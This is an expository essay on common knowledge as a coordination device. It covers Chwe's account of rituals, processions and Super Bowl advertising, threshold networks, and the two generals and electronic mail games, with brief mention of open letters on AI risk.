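# Common knowledge and public statements as coordination devices, from rituals to open letters on AI risk

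## Common knowledge and coordination

In philosophy and economics, a fact is common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Common knowledge matters most in coordination games, where each person's best choice is to do what enough others do. Joining a protest or signing a letter that might anger an employer can be a coordination game, because many people would do it only if others did too. In *Rational Ritual*, Michael Chwe (2001) argued that ceremonies, broadcasts and other public events help such people because each of them learns something and also learns that everyone else has learned it. The same reasoning applies to open letters, including those in which researchers and technology company employees have warned about the risks of artificial intelligence. A letter may persuade its readers, or it may let people who already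 agree find out how many others do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker told the interview series Social Science Bites that by "common knowledge" he does not mean the everyday sense of conventional wisdom or an open secret. Everyone may know an open secret, but it is not common knowledge, because nobody can be sure how much the others know.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

Suppose ten colleagues all think their firm is about to sell an unsafe product. Each would say so in public if at least five of the others did, but none wants to be one of only two or three. Five is each person's threshold, the number of others she must expect to speak before she joins them. A consultant asks each of them in confidence and finds that all ten are willing on those terms. Whether they speak out depends on how the consultant reports this to them.

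Suppose she writes to each person separately and does not mention the others. The result is then private knowledge, meaning that each person knows it but has no information about whether others do. One of the ten, Ana, has learned that the other nine would speak if they expected others to join them. But a colleague who never received the result has little reason to expect that, and Ana cannot tell how many received it. If she is cautious, she keeps quiet. If all ten reason this way, nobody speaks, even though everyone was willing to speak with others.

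Now suppose each message adds that the other nine people have the result too. The result is then shared knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, but the chain of knowing that others know it stops at some level. Ana knows that Ben has the result, but not whether his message included the extra line. Without that line, Ben would be in Ana's earlier position, unsure whether the others have the result, and would probably stay silent. Another line telling each person that the others know that everyone knows would only move the uncertainty up a level. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) attributes the weakness of shared knowledge to this limited depth, because there is always a higher level that may change who knows what.

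If the consultant reads the result aloud with all ten in the room, the result becomes common knowledge. Ana sees Ben hear it, and sees that he sees her hear it. The announcement is a public signal, which is information that everyone receives and can see the others receiving. Each of the ten can now speak, reasonably expecting that at least five others will too.

They still might not act. The ten know that all of them are willing to, but not that all of them will. If Ana expects the others to do nothing despite the meeting, she does best to do nothing too. It would help if someone at the meeting proposed that they write to the board together on Monday.

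People can sometimes coordinate with only private knowledge. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015) simulates people who follow an "egoist" rule. An egoist checks that enough neighbours are willing and then joins, assuming that everybody knows what he knows. If ten egoists each received a private message, they would all speak and succeed. But if the consultant had written only to Ana, and Ana were an egoist, she would have spoken alone.

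Chwe uses email as a small example of this, since a sender can choose between an open list of recipients and blind copies. The same text reaches the same people either way, but only the open list shows each of them who else has it. The experimental paper *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) drew the three-way distinction in similar terms, with participants receiving information separately, through a messenger to both, or over a loudspeaker.

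The definitions can be put more exactly. Let E(A) mean that everyone in the group knows A. Then E(A) is shared knowledge at the first level, E(E(A)) is shared knowledge at the second, and A is common knowledge when every statement in the endless series E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on is true. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) says "mutual knowledge" where this terminology has "shared".)

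Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives an equivalent definition that avoids the endless list. It uses a collection of situations, beginning with every situation that some member of the group cannot rule out. If some member could not rule out a further situation were one of these the actual one, that situation is added too, and so on until nothing new turns up. A is common knowledge if it is true in every situation in the collection. In the case of shared knowledge above, Ana cannot rule out that Ben's message lacked the extra line. In that situation, Ben could not rule out that Carl never got the result, and if Carl had not got it, he could not rule out that the others are unwilling. The collection therefore contains a situation in which the ten are not all willing, so their willingness is not common knowledge, even though all ten know of it.

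The obvious objection to the idea of common knowledge is that nobody thinks through endless levels. The philosopher David Lewis answered it in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his answer as three conditions on a public event such as the consultant's meeting. Everyone knows that the event took place, anyone who knows this can infer that everyone else knows it too, and the event gives everyone grounds to believe the fact in question. If people also know that they share the same background and standards of reasoning, each further level follows, whether or not anybody works it out. In two studies, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that people do infer deep mutual understanding from public events, though they sometimes infer too much or confuse who knows what.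 How many levels coordination needs is a separate question in game theory.

### When joining pays

Cautious people stay out and bold people join, and a simple set of payoffs shows how cautious is cautious enough. Say that speaking out pays Ana 1 if it succeeds, meaning that at least five others speak, and costs her L if it fails. Silence pays 0. If she believes that success has probability p, speaking is worth

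p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

on average. This is at least zero when p(1 + L) ≥ L, so she speaks when

p ≥ L/(1 + L).

If failure is as bad for her as success is good, L = 1 and she needs to believe that success has a probability of at least 1/2. If failure is four times as bad, because she might lose her job, L = 4 and the probability must be at least 4/5.

The p in this rule is a belief about nine other people, and a moderate change in Ana's opinion of each can change it a lot. Suppose she thinks that each of the nine will speak independently with the same probability. If that probability is 40 percent, the chance that at least five speak is about 27 percent. At 50 percent it is one half, and at 65 percent it is about 83 percent, which is enough for her to speak even when L = 4. Independence is a generous assumption, since colleagues watch each other and respond to the same events. If the nine will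 either all speak or all stay silent, a 65 percent chance for each is also a 65 percent chance of success, and Ana stays quiet if she might lose her job.

The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody has reason to change course alone. Either everyone speaks and gets 1, or everyone is silent and gets 0. Lewis took an example from Rousseau in which hunters eat well if they catch a stag together and badly if each catches a rabbit, but the stag escapes if even one of them leaves. Each hunter does best to stay if all the others stay, and to go after rabbits if anyone else does, so the group can keep eating badly indefinitely. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, describes a march that millions of people would each join if a million others did. Such a march can fail to happen simply because no one expects it to, and the organiser's job is to change those expectations.

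### The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma

Many failures of collective action look like this from outside but work differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would do better if all cooperated. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if we remove the threshold and assume that each colleague who speaks makes the product a little safer, which is worth 0.1 to each of the ten, but reduces the speaker's own payoff by 0.3. The table compares Ana's payoffs in the two games.

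| Others who speak | Coordination: Ana speaks | Coordination: Ana is silent | Dilemma: Ana speaks | Dilemma: Ana is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −L | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the dilemma, Ana always gains 0.2 by keeping quiet. Learning for certain that all nine others will speak would please her, but she would still keep quiet.

More knowledge can even prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later knows that her neighbour will have nothing to gain from helping her once his own harvest is in. She expects no help, so she gives none, and both lose part of their crop. Her expectation is correct, and learning more about his reasoning would not change her mind.

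Whether a statement changes behaviour therefore depends on which game its readers are in. A reader who would act if she were sure that enough others would may need only a statement that makes her sure. But if she would rather let the others do it, then, as Chwe notes, something has to change her motives, such as a legal penalty or the prospect that people will refuse to work with her later. The same is true of two rival firms that would each gain most by carrying on while the other stopped. A letter showing that both would like to stop together does not change that incentive.

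It could still help indirectly. Chwe adds that sanctions also raise a coordination problem, because people usually want to help enforce a rule only if others do. A letter asking rivals to hold back may have the same signatures as a letter gathering support for a rule that binds them all, but the second is more plausibly solving a coordination problem. Real cases are often mixtures, and people in the same crowd may have different incentives. Chwe's protesters include militants who need only a few companions, moderates who need many, and hangers-on who like a big crowd and do not care about the cause. They still face a coordination problem, as long as nobody becomes less willing to join as the crowd grows.

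### Persuasion and participation signals

A public statement can change what people believe about the world, for instance by persuading them that a product is dangerous. It can also change their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. A signature can do this by acting as a participation signal, a public act that shows others how many people they can expect to take part.

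Persuasion and participation signals affect Ana's calculation differently. Persuasion can make an unwilling person willing, or raise the value of success. If success is worth V to her instead of 1, she needs a probability of only L/(V + L), so with L = 4, doubling V from 1 to 2 lowers the required probability from 80 percent to 67. A participation signal changes p but not the probability she needs. The ten colleagues are already convinced, so another report on the product's defects might do nothing, while a page with six names could be enough. Such signals can also backfire, because a page that has only two names after a month is evidence that few others will join.

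In practice the effects are hard to tell apart. A long list of expert names signals participation to other experts, and it also gives everyone else evidence about the facts, since people reasonably rely on expert opinion. If more people act after a statement appears, that alone does not show which effect caused them to act.

Participation signals can have the most effect under pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 percent believed that most whites in their own area favoured it. Some of the 72 percent may have been right about their own area, but more than half must have been mistaken, because if 15 percent of a population holds a view, the areas where it has a majority must contain less than 30 percent of that population. Pluralistic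 ignorance is a stronger condition than a lack of common knowledge because it requires false beliefs, whereas the ten colleagues could fail to act merely because each was unsure.

Chinese footbinding may show the difference between persuading people and coordinating them. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose account Chwe retells, parents bound their daughters' feet because a daughter with unbound feet would struggle to marry as long as other families kept up the practice. A family that disliked the custom still had good reason to fear dropping it alone. Reform societies had their members pledge in public not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, and a custom more than a thousand years old collapsed within a generation. The case fits the theory well but is not a clean test of it, because the promise about sons also provided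 husbands for unbound daughters, which changed families' incentives as well as their beliefs about what other families would do.

### Where the ideas came from

Hume saw in 1740 that people who act together, such as two men rowing a boat, need to know what to expect of one another. The modern work begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980). Schelling asked an admittedly unscientific sample of people to match each other's choices without communicating. When told to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When told to meet someone in New York with no place agreed, a majority of his respondents, who were mostly in or near New Haven, picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such obvious meeting points focal points. They work because they are conspicuous, even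 if they are not fair or wise. A couple separated in a department store will follow any prominent sign that tells lost people where to meet, whoever put it up. Schelling saw the same need for a conspicuous signal in a leaderless crowd, whose members wait for an incident that assures each of them that he will not be acting alone.

Lewis built on Schelling to explain how a convention such as driving on the right can last without anyone having agreed to it. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. Lewis also named common knowledge, but later regretted the term because "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge", or even true. This caveat matters because a false rumour can coordinate a crowd as well as a fact can.

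Aumann supplied the mathematics that economists adopted and proved that the endless levels can matter. If two people start from the same beliefs, and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. Aumann then described a case with four equally likely states in which each person knows the other's estimate, but one does not know that the other knows his estimate, and their estimates stay at 1/2 and 1/3. Cubitt and Sugden point out in *Common knowledge, salience and convention* that game theorists took the concept from later formulations such as Aumann's and overlooked much of what was distinctive in Lewis's. Lewis's account started from a public event that people witness together, and Chwe studied royal processions and Super Bowl advertisements as events of this kind.

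## Chwe's argument about rituals and public events

### Two co-workers on a bus

Chwe introduces the argument of *Rational Ritual* with the example of two co-workers separated by the crowd on a bus ride home. One stands near the front door and the other near the back. Before their usual stop, an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to both of them to join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but mainly for the other's company, and each has to decide alone whether to get off.

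If one passenger, Maya, cannot see the other, Tom, she does not know whether he heard the shout, so she stays on the bus. If she sees him look up, she knows that he heard. But unless he has also seen her, he may think that she missed it and stay on himself. The problem goes away if their eyes meet, because each then sees that the other heard. If the person shouting were Tom's girlfriend and he meant to join her whatever Maya did, Maya would only need to know that he had heard.

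In an appendix, Chwe works the example out with numbers. Getting off together is worth 6 to each of them, staying on is worth 4, and getting off alone is worth 0. Each is as likely to be asleep as awake, and anyone asleep stays on. Suppose both are awake and Maya can see Tom, but he is facing away from her. As far as he knows, there is only an even chance that she heard the shout, so getting off is worth at most

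½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3

to him, and he stays on for 4. Maya can work this out, so she stays on too, although both of them heard the shout and she knows that he did. If they face each other, getting off together becomes an equilibrium, though staying on is still one as well.

The result depends on the numbers. Tom would be willing to get off if he thought Maya was at least two-thirds likely to join him, so if he were 90 percent sure she was awake, they could have their drink without any eye contact.

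### Publicity and content

Chwe applies the same reasoning to political power. The more others support a ruler, the more willing people are to support him, whether because they want to agree with their neighbours or because they fear them. The content of a ceremony might persuade them that the ruler is holy or strong. Because the ceremony is public, each of them also knows that everyone else has received the message, and this could help keep him in power even if nobody's opinion of him changed. The same words delivered to each subject in private would not have that effect.

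Bread in Egypt is an example that involves no ceremony. The government had held the price of a loaf constant for nearly thirty years when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, and major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had changed, but they could not tell how many others had noticed. Small changes are also easier to miss, so publicity is not the only difference between the two cases.

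Much of the book is an argument with scholars who explained rituals by their meaning. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had written about royal progresses, monarchs' tours of their territory. When Elizabeth I of England travelled, townsmen dressed up as virtues such as wisdom and justice. The fourteenth-century Javanese king Hayam Wuruk rode in the middle of his procession, with a princess representing each point of the compass. Moroccan kings kept moving to show that they could defend what they claimed to own. Geertz focused on how these displays differed, while Chwe asks why all these monarchs went on tour. His answer is that a procession reaches far more people than could gather in one place, and each onlooker knows that people further along the road have seen the same thing or soon will.

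Geertz compared a touring king to a wolf spreading its scent through its territory. Chwe objects that an animal that smells the scent at one spot doesn't infer the whole trail, whereas a villager who sees the king infers the rest of the route, much as someone who sees an advertisement everywhere infers that everybody else has seen it. Chwe accepts that content also matters, since Hayam Wuruk's subjects would not have understood Elizabeth's procession. People cannot know what a crowd has learned from an event unless they know how the crowd interprets it.

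The French Revolution is a harder case for explanations based on meaning. If ceremonies draw their power from a society's existing beliefs, it is unclear how revolutionaries who rejected those beliefs could have used ceremonies so effectively. Chwe points out that with their festivals, mass oaths, liberty trees and revolutionary colours, everyone taking part could see the others taking part. He explains the metric system and the ten-day week in a similar way. A new unit of weight is useful only if other people use it, so adopting one is a coordination problem. Someone who saw her neighbours weighing flour in the new units learned that they had gone along with at least that much of the new order. She may not have learned much more, since a shopkeeper could use kilograms just because his customers did.

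### Repetition, circles and a prison chapel

If publicity matters this much, it should help explain the form of rituals as well as their size. Ritual speech is repetitive, and the usual explanation is that people are more likely to hear a repeated message. Chwe adds that a listener who notices the repetition also knows that others have probably heard the message, including anyone whose attention wandered the first time.

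The anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who studied the circumcision ceremony of the Merina of Madagascar, thought that fixed speech and song gave the speaker authority by leaving listeners no way to answer back. Chwe argues that the fixed order helps listeners know what the others have heard. Someone who pays attention only at the end can still infer what someone who paid attention only at the beginning heard. Group dancing has a similar use, because everyone notices when a dancer loses interest and disrupts the pattern.

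People sitting in a circle facing inwards can see whether the others are paying attention. Chwe's examples include the kivas of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico, round, partly underground rooms where people presumably sat facing each other. Another is the city hall in Fort Worth, Texas, where the architect Edward Durrell Stone put the seats in concentric circles so that audience members could see each other's reactions. A circle can also simply be a symbol of unity. One observer of the French revolutionary festivals praised the circle as a sign of unanimous agreement, and another praised the spectacle of an audience that could see itself. When revolutionaries turned churches into temples, they closed off the side chapels so that people could see the whole space at a glance. Symbolizing unity would not have required this, so it is some evidence that visibility mattered to them.

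Chwe also discusses the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A ring of cells surrounds a central lodge from which an inspector can see every prisoner without being seen. The philosopher Michel Foucault treated it as the model of a modern form of power based on surveillance, in contrast to an older form based on public spectacle. Chwe points out that Bentham's design also had a chapel above the lodge. Because every prisoner could see the centre, they could all attend services without leaving their cells.

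This suggests a second reason for the blinds on the inspector's windows. They keep each prisoner unsure whether he is being watched, which was Foucault's point, but they also prevent a sleeping or overpowered guard from becoming a public signal that all the prisoners would see at once. Joseph Ragen, a warden at Stateville prison in Illinois, faced this problem in one of the prison's round cell houses, which had an open central tower. He told visitors that every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned, and he posted guards elsewhere in the building as well.

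### The advertising evidence

The book's most systematic evidence comes from American television. Chwe calls a good "social" if people are more likely to buy it when others buy it too. The reason might be technical, as with computer owners who want to exchange files, or social, as with hosts who want to serve a beer their guests know and like. Viewers of a hit programme know that many other people are watching. If common knowledge helps to sell social goods, their makers should advertise on popular programmes and be willing to pay more per viewer to do so.

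Commercials during the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, roughly fit this pattern. Between 1989 and 2000 there were 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereals. The audience leans male, which might explain the beer and car commercials but less obviously explains those for diet cola or credit cards.

For a closer test, Chwe examined 119 brands that advertised on the three main networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed 18 of them as social: thirteen beers, Gallo wines, Domino's Pizza, the Apple Macintosh, IBM hardware and the US Army. The other 101 included cereals, detergents and deodorants. The audience research company Nielsen supplied estimates of each programme's audience and the cost of a commercial. Social brands appeared on programmes with an average audience of 7.1 million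 households, compared with 5.6 million for the other brands. They paid an average of $10.20 per thousand households, compared with $5.40 for the others.

Some of this difference arises because advertisers pay more to reach certain people, such as households with high incomes. When Chwe adjusted only for the month, social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. After he also adjusted for the age, sex, income and location of the audience, and for the share of all households that a campaign reached at least once in the month, the difference fell by almost three quarters, to $1.17. That is about 20 percent of a typical price.

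When Chwe compared campaigns of similar reach and total cost, makers of social goods still tended to pay more. This counts against the explanations that they paid more to reach people who seldom watch television, or because their large campaigns used up the cheaper slots. Popular programmes might also be more expensive for all advertisers because viewers remember commercials on them better or take an expensive slot as a sign of quality, but Chwe sees no obvious reason why these effects should matter more for beer than for detergent.

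The main weakness, as Chwe acknowledges, is that the 18 social brands are mostly beers, so the remaining difference may have more to do with beer drinkers than with coordination. He also calls his classification fairly ad hoc. The two computer brands don't fit the pattern. They appeared on programmes with an average audience of only 5.4 million households, slightly smaller than for the nonsocial brands. Chwe notes that the pattern is clearer without computers, Canon cameras and the Army, which he sets apart because everything else in the sample costs no more than a few dollars. But computers should show the effect best, because their buyers have the clearest reason in the sample to match each other.

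Publicity can also be valuable for reasons unrelated to coordination. Master Lock advertised on the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row. Someone who buys a padlock wants thieves to have heard that it is tough, but does not need other people to buy the same one. The television data give the theory modest support, because they fit its predictions but also fit several other explanations of why brewers like popular programmes.

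### Why close friends can do better than many acquaintances

People who cannot hold a ceremony or buy a commercial have to rely on talking to each other, and whether this works depends on who talks to whom. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) compares two ways of connecting four people, an example Chwe also uses in the book. Each person has a threshold of three, meaning that she joins only if she is certain that at least three people, including herself, will join. She tells her threshold to the people she is linked to, and everyone knows who is linked to whom.

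In the first network, Eve, Finn, Gita and Hal form a square. Eve talks to Finn and Hal, and Gita also talks to Finn and Hal, but Eve and Gita do not talk to each other. Eve therefore knows that three people, including herself, would act if three did. She still has to work out what Finn will do:

1. Eve does not know Gita's threshold. For all she knows, Gita would never join.
2. If so, Finn would know it, because he talks to Gita. He would then need both Eve and Hal to join.
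3. Finn does not talk to Hal, so he could not be certain of Hal, and he would stay out.
4. Eve therefore cannot be certain of Finn. By the same reasoning she cannot be certain of Hal, so she stays out.

The others are in the same position, so nobody acts, even though each of them knows that enough people are willing.

The second network, a kite, also has four links. Eve, Finn and Gita all talk to each other, and Hal talks only to Gita. Eve now knows Finn's and Gita's thresholds, and knows that they know each other's. The willingness of all three is common knowledge among them, so they can act. Hal stays out because he knows nothing about Eve or Finn.

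The three friends could still all stay at home, but Chwe assumes that when more than one equilibrium is possible, people reach the one with the most participation. The square fails only at first. If everyone could pass on what her neighbours had told her, all four people in either network would know every threshold after a second round of conversation, and all four could act. The triangle lets three of them act sooner.

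In larger groups, not everyone needs common knowledge with everyone else. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) shows that networks with just enough links for coordination sort people into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. People within a stage need common knowledge among themselves, while those in later stages need to hear about the earlier ones. According to *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009), many different networks can usually meet these needs, and one pattern works for any mix of thresholds, the numbers of participants that different people require before they join. If the most cautious person needs six participants, any six people form a core, which De Jaegher compares to a committee. Everyone in the core talks to everyone else in it, and all the others hear from the core.

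These models help explain why close friends can matter more than acquaintances in organising a protest, even though news spreads faster through acquaintances. Close friends tend to know each other, so news that travels only between them keeps returning to the same people. Chwe illustrates this with thirty people who each get information from three others. When the links join close friends, four steps bring in information from only about a third of the group. When they join scattered acquaintances, four steps bring in information from almost everyone. Yet the sociologist Doug McAdam found that close friendships mattered more among people who had volunteered for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Volunteers with a close friend among the other potential participants were more likely to take part, while those with only an acquaintance among them were not.

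McAdam suggested that close friends have more influence over each other. Chwe shows that communication alone could produce the same pattern, because a person whose friends know each other is in a position like Eve's in the kite. In the simulations in Chwe's 1999 paper, close ties worked better than scattered ties when thresholds were low but worse when they were high, because a circle of friends can quickly find three willing members but may take a long time to connect fifteen.

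Chwe proposes a way to check this explanation. Researchers who survey protesters often ask whether their friends took part, and they could also ask whether those friends knew each other. If friends matter through their influence, two of a person's close friends should have about the same effect whether or not they know each other, but if they matter through common knowledge, they should have more effect when they do.

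Two later studies support the idea that the shape of a network matters. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018), in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, put 165 people into small networks with programmed partners and found that messages moved their choices closer to what the theory predicted, even when it predicted that they would stay out. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, use a mathematical model to show that people who need to act together with their neighbours can do so on a grid but not along a line, even when everyone has learned that conditions are favourable.

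### Rival explanations of ritual

Common knowledge is only one possible reason why rituals help people act together. Painful or expensive rituals may also work as proof of commitment. Someone who plans to leave a group or exploit it has little reason to go through such a ritual to join, so those who do seem more trustworthy to the others. *Rational Ritual* does not discuss this account, but publicity alone cannot explain the pain or expense, because a short, comfortable meeting would be enough to inform people about each other.

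Another possibility is that moving or chanting together creates an emotional bond. Chwe considers a version by Eugene d'Aquili and Charles Laughlin, who argued that rhythmic stimulation puts group members into a similar state of pleasurable arousal, which makes it easier for them to act together. He replies that if arousal were the full explanation, each person could be aroused separately and nobody would need to gather. This is a good answer to a purely physiological theory, but a weaker one to the idea that people bond with those they move in time with, since that bonding also requires people to gather.

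The sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote of "collective effervescence", the shared excitement of people gathered in one place. Chwe accepts that such feelings are important but denies that they define a ritual. Jewish families hold the Passover seder in their separate homes, and someone singing the national anthem alone can feel united with others because she knows they are singing it too. He also cites a detailed study of an unplanned anti-war demonstration. When a few students started to build a barricade, others argued with them over tactics and the risk of arrest, and many of the 250 students there were still arguing after it was built. They do not seem to have been swept up in a common emotion. These examples show that people can take part in a ritual without gathering, and that a crowd may share little emotion, but they do not rule out that emotion has an effect when it is present.

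Most real ceremonies cannot settle the matter because they combine several of these things. A painful initiation in front of the whole village proves the initiate's commitment and also makes it common knowledge. Separating the explanations requires events that differ in only one respect:

- **Publicity:** Two audiences hear the same speech, but only one can see who else is listening. Chwe's account predicts that this audience will coordinate better, even if the speech is dull and attending costs nothing.
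- **Cost:** Two groups hold equally public ceremonies, but one demands a real sacrifice. If its members trust each other more afterwards, especially where cheating would pay, the sacrifice has done something that publicity did not.
- **Synchrony:** People move either in time or out of time while seeing equally well who is taking part. They have the same information about each other in both cases, so any difference in how well they cooperate must come from the movement.
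- **Presence:** Some people attend a ceremony and others watch it live at home, knowing how many are watching. An advantage for those who attend would favour Durkheim, provided that the two groups are equally sure of each other's attention.

Publicity alone should not change what people do in a prisoner's dilemma, so if a ritual makes people cooperate in one, something other than publicity is probably involved.

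### Whether the argument can be tested

Chwe chose the ceremonies in the book himself, so they are not a test of this kind. He says his aim was to explore unexpected connections, not to treat any topic comprehensively. Juliette Rouchier, who reviewed the book in 2002 for the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, found the link between ritual and rationality convincing but objected that Chwe could only explain his cases after the fact. She thought he neglected history and the symbols a society already has, and overlooked that people can more easily find out what others think by asking them.

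The book's own examples show why the first objection is serious. People sitting in a circle have common knowledge because they can see each other. Prisoners in the panopticon cannot see each other, yet Chwe says they have common knowledge of their surveillance because they can all see the tower and all understand the building. Each explanation is plausible, but if opposite arrangements can both produce common knowledge, Chwe needs to specify in advance which arrangements would not.

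Chwe does not seem to have answered the review. The book comes closest to an answer at the end of the advertising study, where he writes that his argument is testable and "not just a logical nicety". That is fair, since the data could have gone against him, but the study tests how companies buy commercials and does not show whether royal progresses kept kings in power.

Chwe has a better defence against the charge of neglecting history. The book describes how a church in Leipzig held peace prayers every Monday from 1982, so that by 1989 people who wanted to protest against the East German government knew when and where to find each other without any announcement. In the network models, people do ask each other what they think, and sometimes this works and sometimes it does not. Eve asked both of her neighbours in the square and got encouraging answers, but she still could not tell what either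 of them had heard from Gita.

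## How much common knowledge coordination requires in theory

Eve stays home in the square network because Chwe assumes that she joins only if she is certain that enough others will. Most people would accept some risk. On the bus, Tom would get off if he thought Maya was at least two-thirds likely to join him. Coordination may therefore need much less than full common knowledge. How much less depends on how bad a failed attempt would be and on how people get their information.

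### Two generals

Computer scientists have discussed the problem since the 1970s as a puzzle about unreliable networks. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, tell it as a story about two generals camped on hilltops above an enemy. They win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

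The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. The first general does not know that it arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. But the second does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that the first will not attack without it. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, then he is the one who does not know whether his message arrived.

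No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If no message arrives, the second general does not know about the plan, so there can be no joint attack. Suppose that some number of messages is too few but one more would be enough. Whoever sends that extra message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if the message did not arrive. The smaller number would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction. A guaranteed joint attack requires every level of knowledge, and each delivered message adds only one.

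Other tasks need only a few levels. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses also discuss, a father tells his children that at least one of them has mud on his forehead, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that he is muddy. Each child sees every forehead except his own. If two are muddy, all the children can already see some mud, so the announcement tells them nothing new, but without it the two could never work out the answer. After it, each muddy child expects the other to say yes at once if the other sees no mud. When both say no, each realises that he is muddy. Two muddy children need two levels of knowledge, three need three, and so on. Telling each child the same thing in secret would not have helped. The puzzle supports Chwe's claim that a public statement can be useful even when everyone already knows its content.

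### The electronic mail game

A real commander would not insist on certainty. Rubinstein (1989) dropped that requirement in *The Electronic Mail Game* and still found that a large but finite number of levels of mutual knowledge can be very different from common knowledge. In his game, the players' computers automatically confirm each message, then confirm the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost.

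Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, retell the game with generals. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared, and he sends a message only if it is. A general gets 1 for taking part in a successful attack and 0 for staying in camp. He loses L if he attacks a prepared enemy or attacks alone. These are Ana's payoffs, so with L = 4 attacking is worthwhile only if success is at least 80 percent likely. Suppose the enemy has a 20 percent chance of being prepared and each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost.

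1. If the second general hears nothing, either the enemy is prepared (20 percent) or the first message got lost (10 percent of the remaining 80). He thinks it about 71 percent likely that the enemy is prepared, so he stays in camp.
2. Suppose the first general sends a message and gets no confirmation. Either his message got lost (10 percent) or it arrived and the reply got lost (9 percent). He thinks it about 53 percent likely that the second general heard nothing and will stay in camp. Success is at most 47 percent likely, so he stays too.
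3. Suppose the second general gets the message and confirms it, but hears no more. By the same arithmetic, he thinks it 53 percent likely that his confirmation got lost. In that case the first general will stay in camp, so he does as well.
4. The same reasoning applies after every later message.

When the enemy is unprepared, at least ten messages get through about 35 percent of the time. Both generals then know that the enemy is unprepared, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several levels, but neither attacks.

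This depends on the loss from failure being larger than the gain from success. If L were 1/2, each general would need only a one-in-three chance of success, so 47 percent would be enough. It also depends on the generals deciding for themselves after the messages stop. Suppose they could commit beforehand to a rule that the first attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second attacks whenever he has received a message. The first would then gain 0.4 on average and the second 0.72, instead of nothing.

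Meeting in person may not solve the problem either. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all at once. A campaign that relies on many small meetings could have the same difficulty, even if everyone attends some of them.

### Common p-belief

The generals would do better with a worse communication system. Suppose that the first general sends one message and the second cannot reply. The first general now thinks it 90 percent likely that the second has the message. If the second will attack on receiving it, attacking is worth

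0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

to the first general, so he attacks. If the message arrives, the second general knows that the enemy is unprepared and that the first is attacking, so he attacks too. Staying in camp is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, explain the difference with the idea of common p-belief. It has the same endless levels as common knowledge but requires less than certainty at each one. Everyone has to be at least p sure of the fact, at least p sure that all the others are that sure too, and so on. If a game with a finite number of actions has an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs, and each person would strictly lose by changing course alone, that equilibrium also exists when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. In the generals' case, p has to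 be at least L/(1 + L), or 0.8. The single message creates common 0.9-belief that the enemy is unprepared. The endless confirmations never create even common 1/2-belief, because whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks it more likely than not that his own last message got lost.

An equivalent definition replaces the list of levels with a single event. Whenever the event happens, everyone is at least p sure that it has happened and at least p sure of the fact in question. An open letter could be such an event for people who need 80 percent confidence, if anyone who has read it is at least 80 percent sure that the others have read it too.

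The exact definition of common p-belief matters. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, considers a weaker condition in which one person believes a fact with probability at least p, believes with at least that probability that the other believes it, and so on back and forth. It is weaker because two statements can each be 90 percent likely while both together are less likely. Morris constructs cases in which this condition almost always holds but the fact is never common p-belief, for any p above one half.

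In larger groups, a threshold can make coordination easier than common p-belief suggests. Suppose Ana's consultant emails the result to all ten colleagues with the recipient list visible, and everyone who opens the message plans to speak. If each of the other nine has an independent 65 percent chance of opening it, Ana thinks there is an 83 percent chance that at least five of them will speak, so she speaks even when L = 4. Yet she thinks there is only about a 2 percent chance that all nine have opened it. The colleagues can therefore coordinate even though each is almost certain that somebody has missed the message.

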